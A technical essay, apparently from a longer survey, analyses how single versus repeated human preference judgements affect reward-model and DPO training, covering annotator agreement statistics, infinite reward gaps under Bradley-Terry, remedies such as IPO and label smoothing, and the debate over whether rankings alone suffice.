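To measure agreement, the researchers used a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Their version penalises a disagreement between −3 and 3 much more than one between −1 and 1. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw answers. It rose to 0.843 after they kept the closest three answers and dropped the pairs whose answers were widely spread, and to 0.878 after they dropped the zeros. The increase came entirely from removing answers, since no annotator changed one.

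The first two rows below use examples from the paper, and the last two are invented.

| Answers | Share preferring the second response | Closest three | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | 50% | −1, 2, 3 | Dropped: the span is 4 |
| −1, −1, 1 | 33% | −1, −1, 1 | Dropped: the average rounds to 0 |
| −3, −3, 3, 3, 3 | 60% | 3, 3, 3 | Score of 3 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 100% | 3, 3, 3 | Score of 3 |

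The last two pairs get the same score, although two of the five annotators strongly preferred the first response in one of them. Under Bradley-Terry, a choice probability of 60% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41. Two of the three annotators agree on the pair in the second row, a larger majority than in the 60% pair, but it is dropped because the annotators' preferences were mild.

The effect of the limit on the span also depends on how many people answered. Of any five answers, at least three must favour the same response, and three answers on the same side are never more than two points apart. So the rule can remove a pair with three or four valid answers, but never one with five, however sharply the annotators disagree.

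Wang and colleagues drop pairs on which annotators disagree widely because they think the true preference can't be estimated with confidence and a score near zero might add noise to the reward model's training. This makes sense if the outlying answer is a mistake. If two people like a response and a third presses the wrong button, ignoring the third answer brings the label closer to what people think.

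Zhang and colleagues found that mistakes explain rather little of the disagreement between annotators. They selected pairs on which annotators favoured different responses, excluding those where everyone had only a slight preference or none. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then examined samples of these pairs by hand, allowing several causes for each. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, the responses are 356 and 53 words long, and an annotator who prefers the shorter one hasn't made a mistake.

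Errors in the responses, which annotators may overlook or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24% of disagreements, so some disagreements do involve a better and a worse answer. But more than three quarters involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. For those pairs, an even split correctly measures what the annotators prefer, and removing it means training the reward model on data that overstate their agreement.

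The individual judgements let us recover the shares, but only coarsely. Four answers without ties can only give a share of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, so a share in MultiPref can never equal a choice probability of 90%.

### Repeated judgements as a check on labelers

Stiennon and colleagues gave some comparisons to several labelers, mainly to check the labelers' work. They showed each labeler the cases where their choice had differed from others', gave feedback, and dismissed the lowest performers. Labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time.

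Very different sets of pairs could produce that average. Every pair might have a choice probability of about 83%, in which case every reward gap would be about 1.6. Or 56% of the pairs might be coin flips while everyone agreed on the other 44%, in which case the gaps would be zero on the coin flips and too large to measure on the rest.

The researchers also combined labelers' answers by majority vote. On pairs with enough shared labels, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If each labeler had a 72% chance of agreeing with the researchers on every pair, independently of the other labelers, the majority would have agreed with them 81% of the time. The lower observed rate suggests that labelers tended to disagree with the researchers on the same pairs, as we would expect if some comparisons are much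 harder than others.

However, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time on a subset of the data, so their judgments weren't a fixed standard. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, but those judgments were joint decisions and no longer measured how often people would choose each summary on their own.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that removing doubtful labels generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and excluding workers with poor agreement didn't help either. Higher agreement may therefore not mean better training data, although the researchers tested this only on summaries.

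Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models could predict the choices of new labelers. They split their labelers into five groups, trained models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the new labelers' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they had been trained on, so they had learned mostly what the groups had in common. But a model can do well on this test by predicting which response a labeler prefers, even if it gets the strength of every preference wrong.

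PrivacyAlign comes closest to a dataset of repeated choices, because it includes every judgement that passed quality checks. It still isn't a plain sample of opinion, because Tamber and colleagues collected at least two judgements for each training pair and asked more people when the answers had no clear majority. At least half of the training pairs have exactly two judgements. Suppose 70% of people would choose message A. The first two annotators would then agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$), and if collection stopped there, the record would show a unanimous vote.

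The choice of pairs also raises agreement. Tamber and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three language models judged the same message better, which removed many pairs where neither message was clearly better. After giving their first answer, annotators also saw an AI-written comparison of the two messages and could revise their answer. Two annotators agreed on the better message 78.1% of the time, but they would probably have agreed less often on pairs chosen at random.

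### Why builders ask once

Stiennon and colleagues report a benefit from collecting three labels per comparison, but write that they usually collect one "in order to maximize label throughput". They paid labelers by the hour, so two extra labels on one pair took time that could have gone to labeling two new pairs.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that labelling 5,000 pairs of short film clips took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or less than a cent per label. The $36 was still more than the roughly $25 of computing time needed to train an Atari agent. Their contractors answered in three to five seconds, which is hardly enough time to read two long responses, and less than checking their facts would take. Lambert says a contract for several batches of human data typically costs about $500,000, and that buyers throw away much of the first batches while they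 settle on a method. Liu and colleagues say that even machine labelling can be too expensive for tens of millions of pairs, so they use their reward model to select pairs for another look.

Judging by how they choose pairs, builders also seem to want labels on as many different responses as possible, though they don't give this as a reason for collecting only one comparison per pair. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at the same time, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and sent people the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. They also needed labels on new behaviour as the agent learned. When they collected all the labels at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept the ball in play endlessly.

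The summary project followed the same pattern. Its first reward model used 10,790 labels, and its last used about 64,700, spread over more than forty combinations of summary sources. Liu and colleagues looked for unlabelled pairs that resembled those their current reward model got wrong. In each project, annotators usually labelled a new pair instead of relabelling an old one. Experiments with a fixed budget can test whether that is a better use of money.

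Builders may also record one comparison per pair because the training loss doesn't require more, though this too is an inference, since none of these builders gives it as a reason. The loss adds one term per record, so it works whether a pair has one record or ten. With seven wins for A and three for B, the sum of the ten terms is lowest at a reward gap of 0.85, which is the log-odds of 70%, so repeated labels would be useful if builders kept them. But Zhang and colleagues describe taking the majority vote as standard practice, and a builder who plans to do that needs only enough votes to find the winner.

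The idea that each comparison has a correct answer also favours recording one comparison per pair, because a second opinion would then be useful only for catching a mistake in the first. The HelpSteer2 paper states this view when it explains its filters. The earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) acknowledges that its comparisons have no unambiguous right answer, especially when two outputs are similar, but still treats low agreement as a difficulty for quality control.

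On live services, the operator may be unable to have a user judge the same pair twice. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that a platform can't control what users ask or require them to repeat a judgement. The advantage of this data is that users know their own questions best. Showing the same two responses to other people would produce more votes, but those people would have to guess what the user wanted.

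### Ranking models and scoring responses

Chatbot Arena has far more votes than any of the human-labelled training sets above, and it ranks language models using many comparisons of the same two models. Its 1.7 million votes on 130 models average about 200 per possible pair. If one model wins 70% of 200 votes against another, the estimated gap between their scores is 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.15.

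But in those 200 votes, visitors typed in different prompts and the two models wrote new responses each time, so each pair of responses almost certainly received only one vote. This doesn't matter for the leaderboard, which needs only one score per model. A developer who reuses the votes to train a reward model needs a score for every response, and the data are extremely sparse for that purpose.

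Sun and colleagues note that estimating $N$ separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 630 for 130 models, and Chatbot Arena has thousands of times as many. But if each response gets its own score and every vote involves two new responses, 1.7 million votes cover 3.4 million responses. Estimating their scores would take about 51 million comparisons, thirty times as many as there are. Reward-model datasets generally have $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, because each response appears in one pair.

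The summary data has the same two levels. Labelers compared summaries from one early model with human-written ones 12,779 times, which gives a precise estimate of how that model compares with people on average. To detect changes in their labelers' standards, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between a fixed model and the human-written summaries in most batches and checked whether the model's win rate changed. It stayed roughly constant. This check didn't require anyone to judge the same two summaries again.

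Cai and Li use repetition between models to detect careless users. They propose showing each user responses from two different models, one of which is known to be better. Suppose people who pay attention prefer the better model's response in a share $\mu$ of cases. A user with attention $\eta$, between 0 and 1, then picks it with probability

$$\tfrac12+\eta\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right).$$

A user who clicks at random has $\eta=0$ and picks each model half the time. As in Xing's model, choices alone can't separate attention from the difference in quality, so Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. With $\mu$ known, a user's voting history shows how careful they are, even though they never see the same responses twice.

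A model's win rate doesn't give a reward for an individual response. A model that wins 70% of its votes can still write the worse answer to a particular prompt, and reinforcement learning will produce new responses that nobody has judged. Sun and colleagues compare the problem to rating a sports team before it has played, when analysts have to predict its strength from its players and funding. A reward model similarly has to predict a response's reward from its text, using people's choices between other responses.

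## Estimating rewards from one comparison per pair

The simplest way to turn comparisons into rewards is to give each response its own reward, based only on its own comparisons. With one comparison per pair, this method gives an infinite reward gap between the two responses in each pair. Developers can force the gaps to be finite, or they can use one reward function for all pairs, as a reward model does.

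### A separate reward for every response

Suppose a labeler compares A with B once and picks A. If A's reward exceeds B's by $d$, this comparison adds $\log(1+e^{-d})$ to the loss, which is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Statisticians call this separation. It occurs when some set of rewards ranks the chosen response above the rejected one in every comparison, because scaling up those rewards then always lowers the loss.

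Ford worked out in 1957 when the estimates are finite, and Fang and colleagues restate his condition. The maximum-likelihood rewards are finite, and unique up to an added constant, if and only if every way of dividing the responses into two groups leaves each group with a response that has beaten one in the other. If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the condition holds, and the best fit gives all three the same reward. If A had beaten C instead, A would have won both its comparisons, and the loss would keep falling as A's reward rose.

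Isolated pairs violate the condition both because the loser in each pair has never beaten the winner and because no comparison connects one pair with another. Without those connections, even finite gaps within the pairs would not put all the responses on one scale.

Ford's condition requires every response to win at least once. Each comparison has one winner, so $N$ responses need at least $N$ comparisons. Reward-model datasets typically have $N/2$, so no pattern of answers could give finite estimates. Collecting more isolated pairs doesn't help, because each one adds two new responses.

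An infinite gap is furthest from the truth when two responses are nearly tied. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. If people are also indifferent between them, the label is equally likely to favour either response, and maximum likelihood estimates an infinite gap in favour of whichever one is labelled better. Bradley-Terry can perfectly capture preferences near 50% with a gap near zero, although Nath and colleagues say it can't. However, a single comparison isn't enough to show that the gap is near zero.

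### What infinite gaps do to direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the language model directly on the preference records, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It defines the reward of a response $y$ as $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$, where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the language model writes $y$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under the reference model from which training started. Training then lowers the Bradley-Terry loss computed from these rewards.

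The ideal model for a given set of rewards satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}.$$

A larger $\beta$ means a larger penalty for moving away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes A and B equally often and people choose A 80% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. The trained model should then write A 16 times as often as B if $\beta=0.5$, and twice as often if $\beta=2$. But if the estimated gap is infinite, the trained model should never write B, whatever $\beta$ is.

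Azar, Rowland and colleagues make this argument against DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. The objective still includes the penalty, but no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward gap. This can happen even when the true preference isn't extreme, because, as *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) explains, one may wrongly infer a choice probability of 1 from the data. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports another point from Azar, Rowland and colleagues, that a separately trained reward model is in practice an important source of regularisation, which DPO removes.

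Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO) instead. It maximizes the probability that the model's response beats a response from a fixed comparison model, minus a penalty of strength $\tau$ for leaving the reference model. This probability can't exceed 1, so even a unanimous preference has a limited effect. For recorded pairs, the loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi(y_l)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2.$$

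With $\tau=0.5$, the target for the logarithm is 1. Training should then raise the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's to about 2.7 times its value under the reference model. The loss rises if the ratio goes above that.

IPO's target is finite but the same for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this amplifies the training signal for pairs with a small true gap and dampens it for pairs with a large one. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* shows that if the model's log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, IPO becomes an ordinary linear regression with the same target value for every record.

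With repeated labels, IPO would distinguish weak preferences from strong ones. Each win for A favours a logarithm of $1/(2\tau)$, and each win for B favours $-1/(2\tau)$, so if A wins a share $p$ of the judgements, the average loss is lowest at $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$. If A wins 60% of the judgements, the logarithm would be 20% of the maximum, and if A wins 99%, it would be 98%. With a single record, the winner's observed share is always 100%, so every pair gets the maximum.

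### Where the probability can go

The DPO loss depends on how likely the winner is relative to the loser, so it can be low even if the model hardly ever writes the winner. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider a dataset in which no response appears in two pairs and a model with a separate parameter for every response. They prove that the DPO loss approaches its minimum exactly when the total probability of the losing responses goes to zero while every winner's probability stays above zero. The remaining probability can go to responses that nobody has judged.

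For example, suppose labelers have compared A and B once and chosen A, and C is a response they have never seen:

| | A | B | C | A's probability divided by B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1 |
| One trained model | 80% | 0.01% | 19.99% | 8,000 |
| Another trained model | 0.08% | 0.00001% | 99.92% | 8,000 |

Both trained models have the same DPO loss and the same IPO loss, although one of them has almost stopped producing the preferred response. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO controls the ratio between the two probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference model.

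To show how training could lead to such a result, Fisch and colleagues analyse a simple language model that draws each word independently. Suppose the model knows five words, all equally likely at first. The winner is "the cat sat here" and the loser is "the cat sat there". The words that appear in both sentences cancel, so DPO only raises the weight of "here" and lowers the weight of "there". At first this makes the winning sentence slightly more likely. But once the log-weight of "here" has risen by 3 and that of "there" has fallen by 3, the probability of the winning sentence has dropped from 1 in 625 to about 1 in 14,000, and the model generates "here here here here" 57% of the time.

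Real language models account for word order and share parameters between responses, so this example exaggerates the danger. The theorem describes where the minima lie, and training may stop long before it reaches a bad one. Fisch and colleagues nevertheless consider their assumptions fairly realistic, because a model may have billions of parameters and a dataset usually has only one or a few annotations per pair. They also cite other researchers who observed preferred responses becoming less likely during DPO training. Changing $\beta$ can slow this down but doesn't move the minima.

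Their remedy is to train a reward model first and then train the language model so that differences between DPO's implied rewards match differences between the reward model's scores. Any real-valued reward model gives finite gaps, and so choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. This is a weak guarantee, because a gap of 30 is finite but gives a probability of almost 1. Whether the gaps are reasonable depends on how the reward model learned them.

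Fisch and colleagues tested the remedy on Reddit summaries labelled by an "oracle" reward model. They varied how often the longer summary won, from 20% to 80% of the pairs in a training set. Their methods performed about as well as DPO on unbiased data and better than DPO and IPO on biased data. The experiment tested robustness to a misleading link between length and preference, so it doesn't show whether the gaps matched the strength of people's preferences.

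### Remedies that fix the size of the gap

Label smoothing is a simpler way to keep gaps finite. It replaces the label 1 with a slightly smaller number, $1-\varepsilon$, as if the other response had won a small share $\varepsilon$ of the judgements. The loss for an isolated pair becomes

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(d)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest when the predicted probability $\sigma(d)$ equals $1-\varepsilon$. The gap is therefore $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 2.20 with 10% smoothing and 4.60 with 1% smoothing. Every isolated pair gets this gap, whether its true choice probability is 51% or 99%.

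Christiano and colleagues assume that 10% of answers are random. Unlike label smoothing, this assumption leaves the best-fitting gap for a single record infinite, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Early stopping ends training before the gap has grown too large. Suppose both rewards start at zero and follow the gradient of the loss for a training time $t$, meaning the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The gap then satisfies

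$$d+e^{d}=1+2t.$$

The gap reaches 1 at a training time of 1.4, 3 at 11, 5 at 76 and 10 at about 11,000. Its growth slows sharply, so stopping somewhat too late does little harm. However, every isolated pair has the same gap at any given time. In a neural network, the gap grows faster for some pairs than for others, depending on how the network represents their texts as well as on the labels.

Fisch and colleagues point out that no single stopping time for DPO suits every pair. In their word-drawing model, the winner's probability falls faster when the two responses are similar, so stopping early enough for similar pairs leaves the others underfitted. Nath and colleagues call early stopping ad hoc. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) consider it unreliable to stop when the loss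 on held-out comparisons is lowest, because that loss is only a loose proxy for the quality of the responses the model writes.

Barla and colleagues instead train several models on separate parts of the data, adjust them to make them comparable, and use the lowest probability that any model assigns to each response. If a single record leads one model to assign a response a high probability, the response therefore gains little unless the other models also assign it a high probability. They report better results than DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their method also performed well on a 34-billion-parameter model.

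Fang and colleagues list two further remedies, a ridge penalty on large rewards and a Bayesian prior. A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the squared rewards to the loss. A prior states which rewards are plausible before anyone has seen the data, and a normal prior leads to the same most likely rewards as a ridge penalty. One can also restrict rewards to a fixed range, as Barla and colleagues do in their description of RLHF. For an isolated pair with one record, the gaps are:

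| Method | Gap given to every pair |
|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Infinite |
| Half a win added to each side | 1.10 |
| Ridge penalty of 0.1 times each squared reward | 1.63 |
| Label smoothing of 10% | 2.20 |
| Early stopping at a training time of 11 | 3.0 |
| Rewards restricted to between 0 and 5 | 5.0 |

These numbers come from the developer's settings. The data contribute only the sign.

### One reward function for all pairs

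In 1973 Springall found a way to use information from other comparisons, which Sun and colleagues recount. Instead of estimating a separate reward for every contestant, he wrote the reward as a weighted sum of features. If $\phi(A)$ is the list of features of response A and $w$ the list of weights, the choice probability becomes

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(w\cdot(\phi(A)-\phi(B))\big).$$

This is logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Suppose the only feature is the number of factual errors, and labelers judge 100 different pairs in which one response has one fewer error than the other. If the response with fewer errors wins 73 times, the estimated reward of avoiding an error is 1.0. Each of these pairs gets a reward gap of 1.0, although it was judged only once. A pair that differs by two errors gets a gap of 2.0, which gives the response with fewer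 errors an 88% probability of being chosen, even if nobody has judged such a pair.

Separation can still occur. If the response with fewer errors won all 100 comparisons, the best-fitting weight would again be infinite. Separation also occurs when there are too many features. With 100 features whose differences are linearly independent across the 100 pairs, some set of weights gives every winner a lead of 10, and multiplying those weights by 10 gives every winner a lead of 100. The model then has as much freedom as if every pair had its own gap. Pooling, the use of one reward function for all pairs, therefore helps only if something limits this freedom.

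A reward model replaces Springall's weighted sum with a neural network, and his features with an embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text. Training still uses the log loss on single labels, and the true choice probability is what minimises that loss on average. Suppose people choose A with probability $p$ and the model predicts $q$. The expected loss of a single record is

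$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q).$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is zero when

$$\frac{p}{q}=\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

which means that $q=p$. With $p=0.73$, the expected loss is 0.583 if the model predicts 73%, 0.693 if it predicts 50%, and 1.25 if it predicts 99%. A model that predicts 99% does better on 73% of the records, but its losses on the other 27% outweigh the gain.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, write the expected loss for a whole dataset. Apart from a term that the model can't change, it is

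$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} n_{AB}\,D\big(p_{AB}\,\|\,q_{AB}\big),$$

where $n_{AB}$ is the number of judgements of the pair and $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities. The number of judgements is only a weight, so nothing in the formula requires it to be more than one. If a reward function gives the true probabilities for all pairs, it minimises the sum even when every weight is one.

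Single comparisons of different pairs can reveal the choice probabilities of all of them if the true reward belongs to the family of functions that the model can learn, and the family is small enough for the amount of data. The log-odds then give the reward gaps, provided that Bradley-Terry is the right link. Whitfill and Slocum's objection that single comparisons can't reveal cardinal values is therefore too strong as a claim about reward models, though it holds for an isolated pair, since its one record fits any choice probability above zero.

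Large neural networks can often learn what the pairs have in common before they memorise individual records. For example, a model might compute each gap as the sum of a part shared by 1,000 pairs and a part specific to one pair. The same side wins 730 of the comparisons, and both parts start at zero and are trained by gradient descent on the summed loss. All 1,000 records contribute to the shared part's gradient, but only one contributes to each separate part's, so the shared part changes faster. When it is within about 1% of its final value of 1.0, no separate part has moved by more than 0.02. If training stops then, the gap reflects the 730 wins. With much longer training, the separate parts grow until the model predicts every recorded choice almost perfectly.

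### How fast the estimates improve

Sun and colleagues prove that pooling with a neural network recovers choice probabilities as the number of comparisons grows. Their theorem relies on these assumptions:

- The embedding of a prompt and response consists of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward depends only on these numbers.
- The true reward changes smoothly with the embedding. A number $b$ measures the smoothness, with larger values for smoother functions.
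- Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and extreme choice probabilities are rare. For either response, the share of compared pairs in which its chance of winning is at most $t$ must be no more than a constant times $t^\alpha$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
- The network has a limited number of non-zero parameters, none larger than 1 in size. The number may grow with the data, but more slowly than the number of comparisons.
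- Training brings the loss close to the lowest value that any such network can reach.

They measure error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with a cap so that one overconfident prediction can't make it infinite. After $n$ comparisons, the expected error is at most a constant times

$$n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)b}{(1+\alpha)b+d}}\;L\,\log^2 n,$$

where $L$ is the depth of the network. The bound shrinks as a power of the number of comparisons. It shrinks faster if the reward is smoother or extreme pairs are rarer, and more slowly if the embedding has more dimensions.

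The dimension makes an enormous difference. With $b=2$ and $\alpha=1$, and leaving aside depth and logarithms, halving the bound takes this many times as many comparisons:

| Embedding dimension | Power of $n$ | Increase in comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.50 | 4 times |
| 10 | −0.29 | 11 times |
| 100 | −0.04 | 67 million times |
| 4,096 | −0.001 | A number with 309 digits |

Language models commonly use embeddings with thousands of dimensions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that 50,000 or even 50 million comparisons are enough. Its upper bound covers every sufficiently smooth reward function, including very complicated ones, and a reward model may learn much faster if people's choices depend on only a few directions in the embedding. The theorem's limit on parameters also excludes reward models that have far more active parameters than comparisons. I read the theorem as an answer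 to the claim that one comparison per pair can't work in principle, and as weak evidence about any particular dataset.

The bound would be even worse if the network took both responses together as one input with $2d$ numbers. At $d=10$, halving the bound would then take 64 times as many comparisons instead of 11. Sun and colleagues avoid this by scoring each response separately with the same network, which also guarantees that swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the gap.

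Because the log-odds are steepest near 0% and 100%, a small error in a choice probability there can produce a large error in the reward gap. An error of one percentage point shifts the gap by about 0.04 near 50%, but by about 0.5 near 98%. Sun and colleagues conclude that labelers should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

Elsewhere in the paper, they recommend the opposite. They show that comparing responses to different prompts tends to produce larger gaps, which makes it easier for labelers to pick the better response. The two recommendations serve different purposes. Wide gaps help put responses in the right order because more of the labels are correct, but estimating the size of a gap requires some comparisons in which labelers pick the worse response.

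The guarantee covers only pairs like those that labelers compared. Sun and colleagues' experiments don't test the size of the gaps between scores, because they used each reward model to choose the best of 500 responses, and this choice depends only on the order of the scores.

### When the shared function is wrong

A reward function that can't represent the true rewards may get even the order wrong. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The language model has only one adjustable parameter, so near the reference model DPO's implied rewards must have the form $a$, $-a$ and 0. No value of $a$ fits all three responses, and the best compromise depends on which pairs labelers compare most often:

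| Most common comparison | Best-fitting $a$ | Implied rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First with third | 1 | 1, −1, 0 |
| First with second | −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Second with third | −2 | −2, 2, 0 |

If labelers mostly compare the first response with the third, the best response gets the lowest reward. Even unlimited labels on every pair don't change this if the proportions stay the same. Real models have far more than one parameter, but Gopalan and colleagues argue that these models still can't represent every reward function.

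A subtler failure occurs when the model does not capture a difference between pairs. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one response is longer than the other by the same amount, and the model has learned no other relevant feature, so it cannot distinguish the pairs. Labelers judge each pair once and choose the longer response in 730 cases. The pooled estimate of the reward gap is $\log(730/270)=0.99$, with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{1000\times0.73\times0.27}=0.07$.

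The estimate looks precise, and it is correct if the longer response has a 73% chance of winning in every pair. But the extra length might add a useful explanation in half the pairs, where the longer response wins 96% of the time, and only padding in the other half, where people are indifferent. The expected number of wins would still be 730, because the average of 96% and 50% is 73%.

| | Every pair at 73% | Half at 96%, half at 50% |
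|---|---|---|
| Expected wins in 1,000 single judgements | 730 | 730 |
| True reward gaps | 1.0 | 3.2 and 0 |
| Average true gap | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Chance that two judgements of a pair agree | 61% | 71% |

In the mixed case, the pooled gap of 1.0 is wrong for every pair, and it isn't the average gap either. Its small standard error only means that the overall share of wins is close to 73%. Judging another 100,000 such pairs once each would make the estimate more precise without revealing the mixture.

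A second, independent judgement of each pair does reveal it. If every pair is at 73%, two judgements agree 61% of the time. In the mixed case, they agree 92% of the time on the useful explanations and 50% of the time on the padding, which averages 71%. In general, the chance of agreement is

$$\bar p^{\,2}+(1-\bar p)^2+2\operatorname{Var}(p),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average choice probability and $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ is its variance across the pairs. With 100 pairs judged twice, the difference between 61% and 71% is about twice the standard error, and with 1,000 pairs it is nearly seven times. To keep the judgements independent, the second should come from a new labeler drawn from the same population.

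Two judgements per pair show how much the choice probabilities vary across pairs, but they don't determine the full distribution. They also provide little information about any particular pair. If both judgements favour the longer response, the pair has a 79% chance of belonging to the 96% group, compared with 66% after one such judgement.

Related problems arise when judgements come from hidden groups of people. Fang and colleagues discuss models in which each judgement comes from one of several groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry rewards. Choice probabilities don't always determine the groups' rewards. With two groups, the probabilities determine the rewards in all but exceptional cases if there are at least five items and data on every pair. Datasets of isolated pairs are far from meeting these conditions.

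A better reward model could separate the useful explanations from the padding without repeated labels. If it learned the distinction, the 500 single judgements in each half would give estimates of about 3.2 and 0, with standard errors of 0.23 and 0.09, and its expected loss on new comparisons would fall from 0.583 to 0.431. But a developer whose model's loss stays at 0.583 can't tell from single judgements whether such a distinction exists. If every pair is at 73%, no model can do better than 0.583, and the developer could find this out by collecting two judgements per pair, which would agree 61% of the time.

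## When a trained model needs preference strength and when order is enough

A reward model can rank responses correctly and still get the size of every gap between their rewards wrong. Sun and colleagues argue that this is harmless because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward will do. Whitfill and Slocum argue that a developer who knows only the order of responses can't tell which language model is best, because one model may be better on some prompts and worse on others. Each position is right for some uses of a reward model.

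### Order consistency

Sun and colleagues call a learned reward $\hat r$ order-consistent if it ranks any two responses the same way as the true reward $r$, even when the responses answer different prompts:

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big)>0.$$

If three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, learned rewards of 0, 1 and 50 preserve their order. Sun and colleagues compare reward models to neural classifiers, which people use for their accuracy even though the probabilities they produce are often overconfident.

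Nobody observes true rewards, so a developer can only check a reward model's ranking of responses against noisy labels. Sun and colleagues assume that labelers pick the better response more reliably as the gap in true reward grows, and prove that a model which agrees closely enough with the labels also mostly agrees with the true ranking. But their proof requires the model to predict more than 85% of labels correctly. If labelers agree with each other only as often as Ouyang and colleagues' labelers did, and answer independently, no model can predict more than about 84% of their labels, so the guarantee doesn't cover data this noisy.

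If only the order of responses matters, the Bradley-Terry loss is optional. Sun and colleagues propose splitting each pair into two separate examples and training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost, without using the other response as input. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward. This works with any standard classifier, including decision trees.

The classifier estimates how often a response beats a random rival. For example, if three responses have rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and labelers compare every pair equally often, the responses win 84%, 57% and 8% of their comparisons. The log-odds of winning are 1.67, 0.30 and −2.40. These are in the right order, but the gaps between them are 1.4 and 2.7, whereas the gaps between the rewards are 1 and 2.

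Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models supplied the preference labels, with error rates from 5% to 38%. The classifiers generally did better and were more robust to wrong labels, but Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

Sun and colleagues tested only how well each reward model picked the best of 500 responses, partly because reinforcement learning would have taken too much compute for so many runs. Their results are therefore evidence that order consistency is enough for selecting responses, but not that it is enough for reinforcement learning.

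Knowing preference strength can help a reward model learn the order, even when only the order matters. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that if people strongly prefer A to C but only weakly prefer A to B, then B must be better than C, although nobody has compared the two.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer's preferences over whole language models. In their example, one model fixes a critical medical error, worth 100 to the developer, and another gives slightly better answers to two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far better overall, and labels that record only the winner for each prompt don't show this.

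They prove that no training algorithm that learns only the order of responses can find the developer's favourite model in every case, however many comparisons it receives. The proof is short:

1. Assume that such an algorithm exists, and let it choose between two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and Model 2 gives the better response to the second.
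2. Imagine two developers who agree about which response to each prompt is better. One cares more about the first prompt and prefers Model 1 overall. The other cares more about the second prompt and prefers Model 2.
3. The labels record only which response is better, so both developers produce the same dataset.
4. The algorithm receives the same input from both developers, so it chooses the same model for both.
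5. That model is the wrong one for one of the developers, which contradicts the assumption.

The proof depends on the limited choice in the first step. If a third model gave the better response to both prompts, both developers would want it and could identify it from the preference order alone. Whitfill and Slocum justify the limit by arguing that a neural network can't represent every possible model and that training keeps the model close to its starting point.

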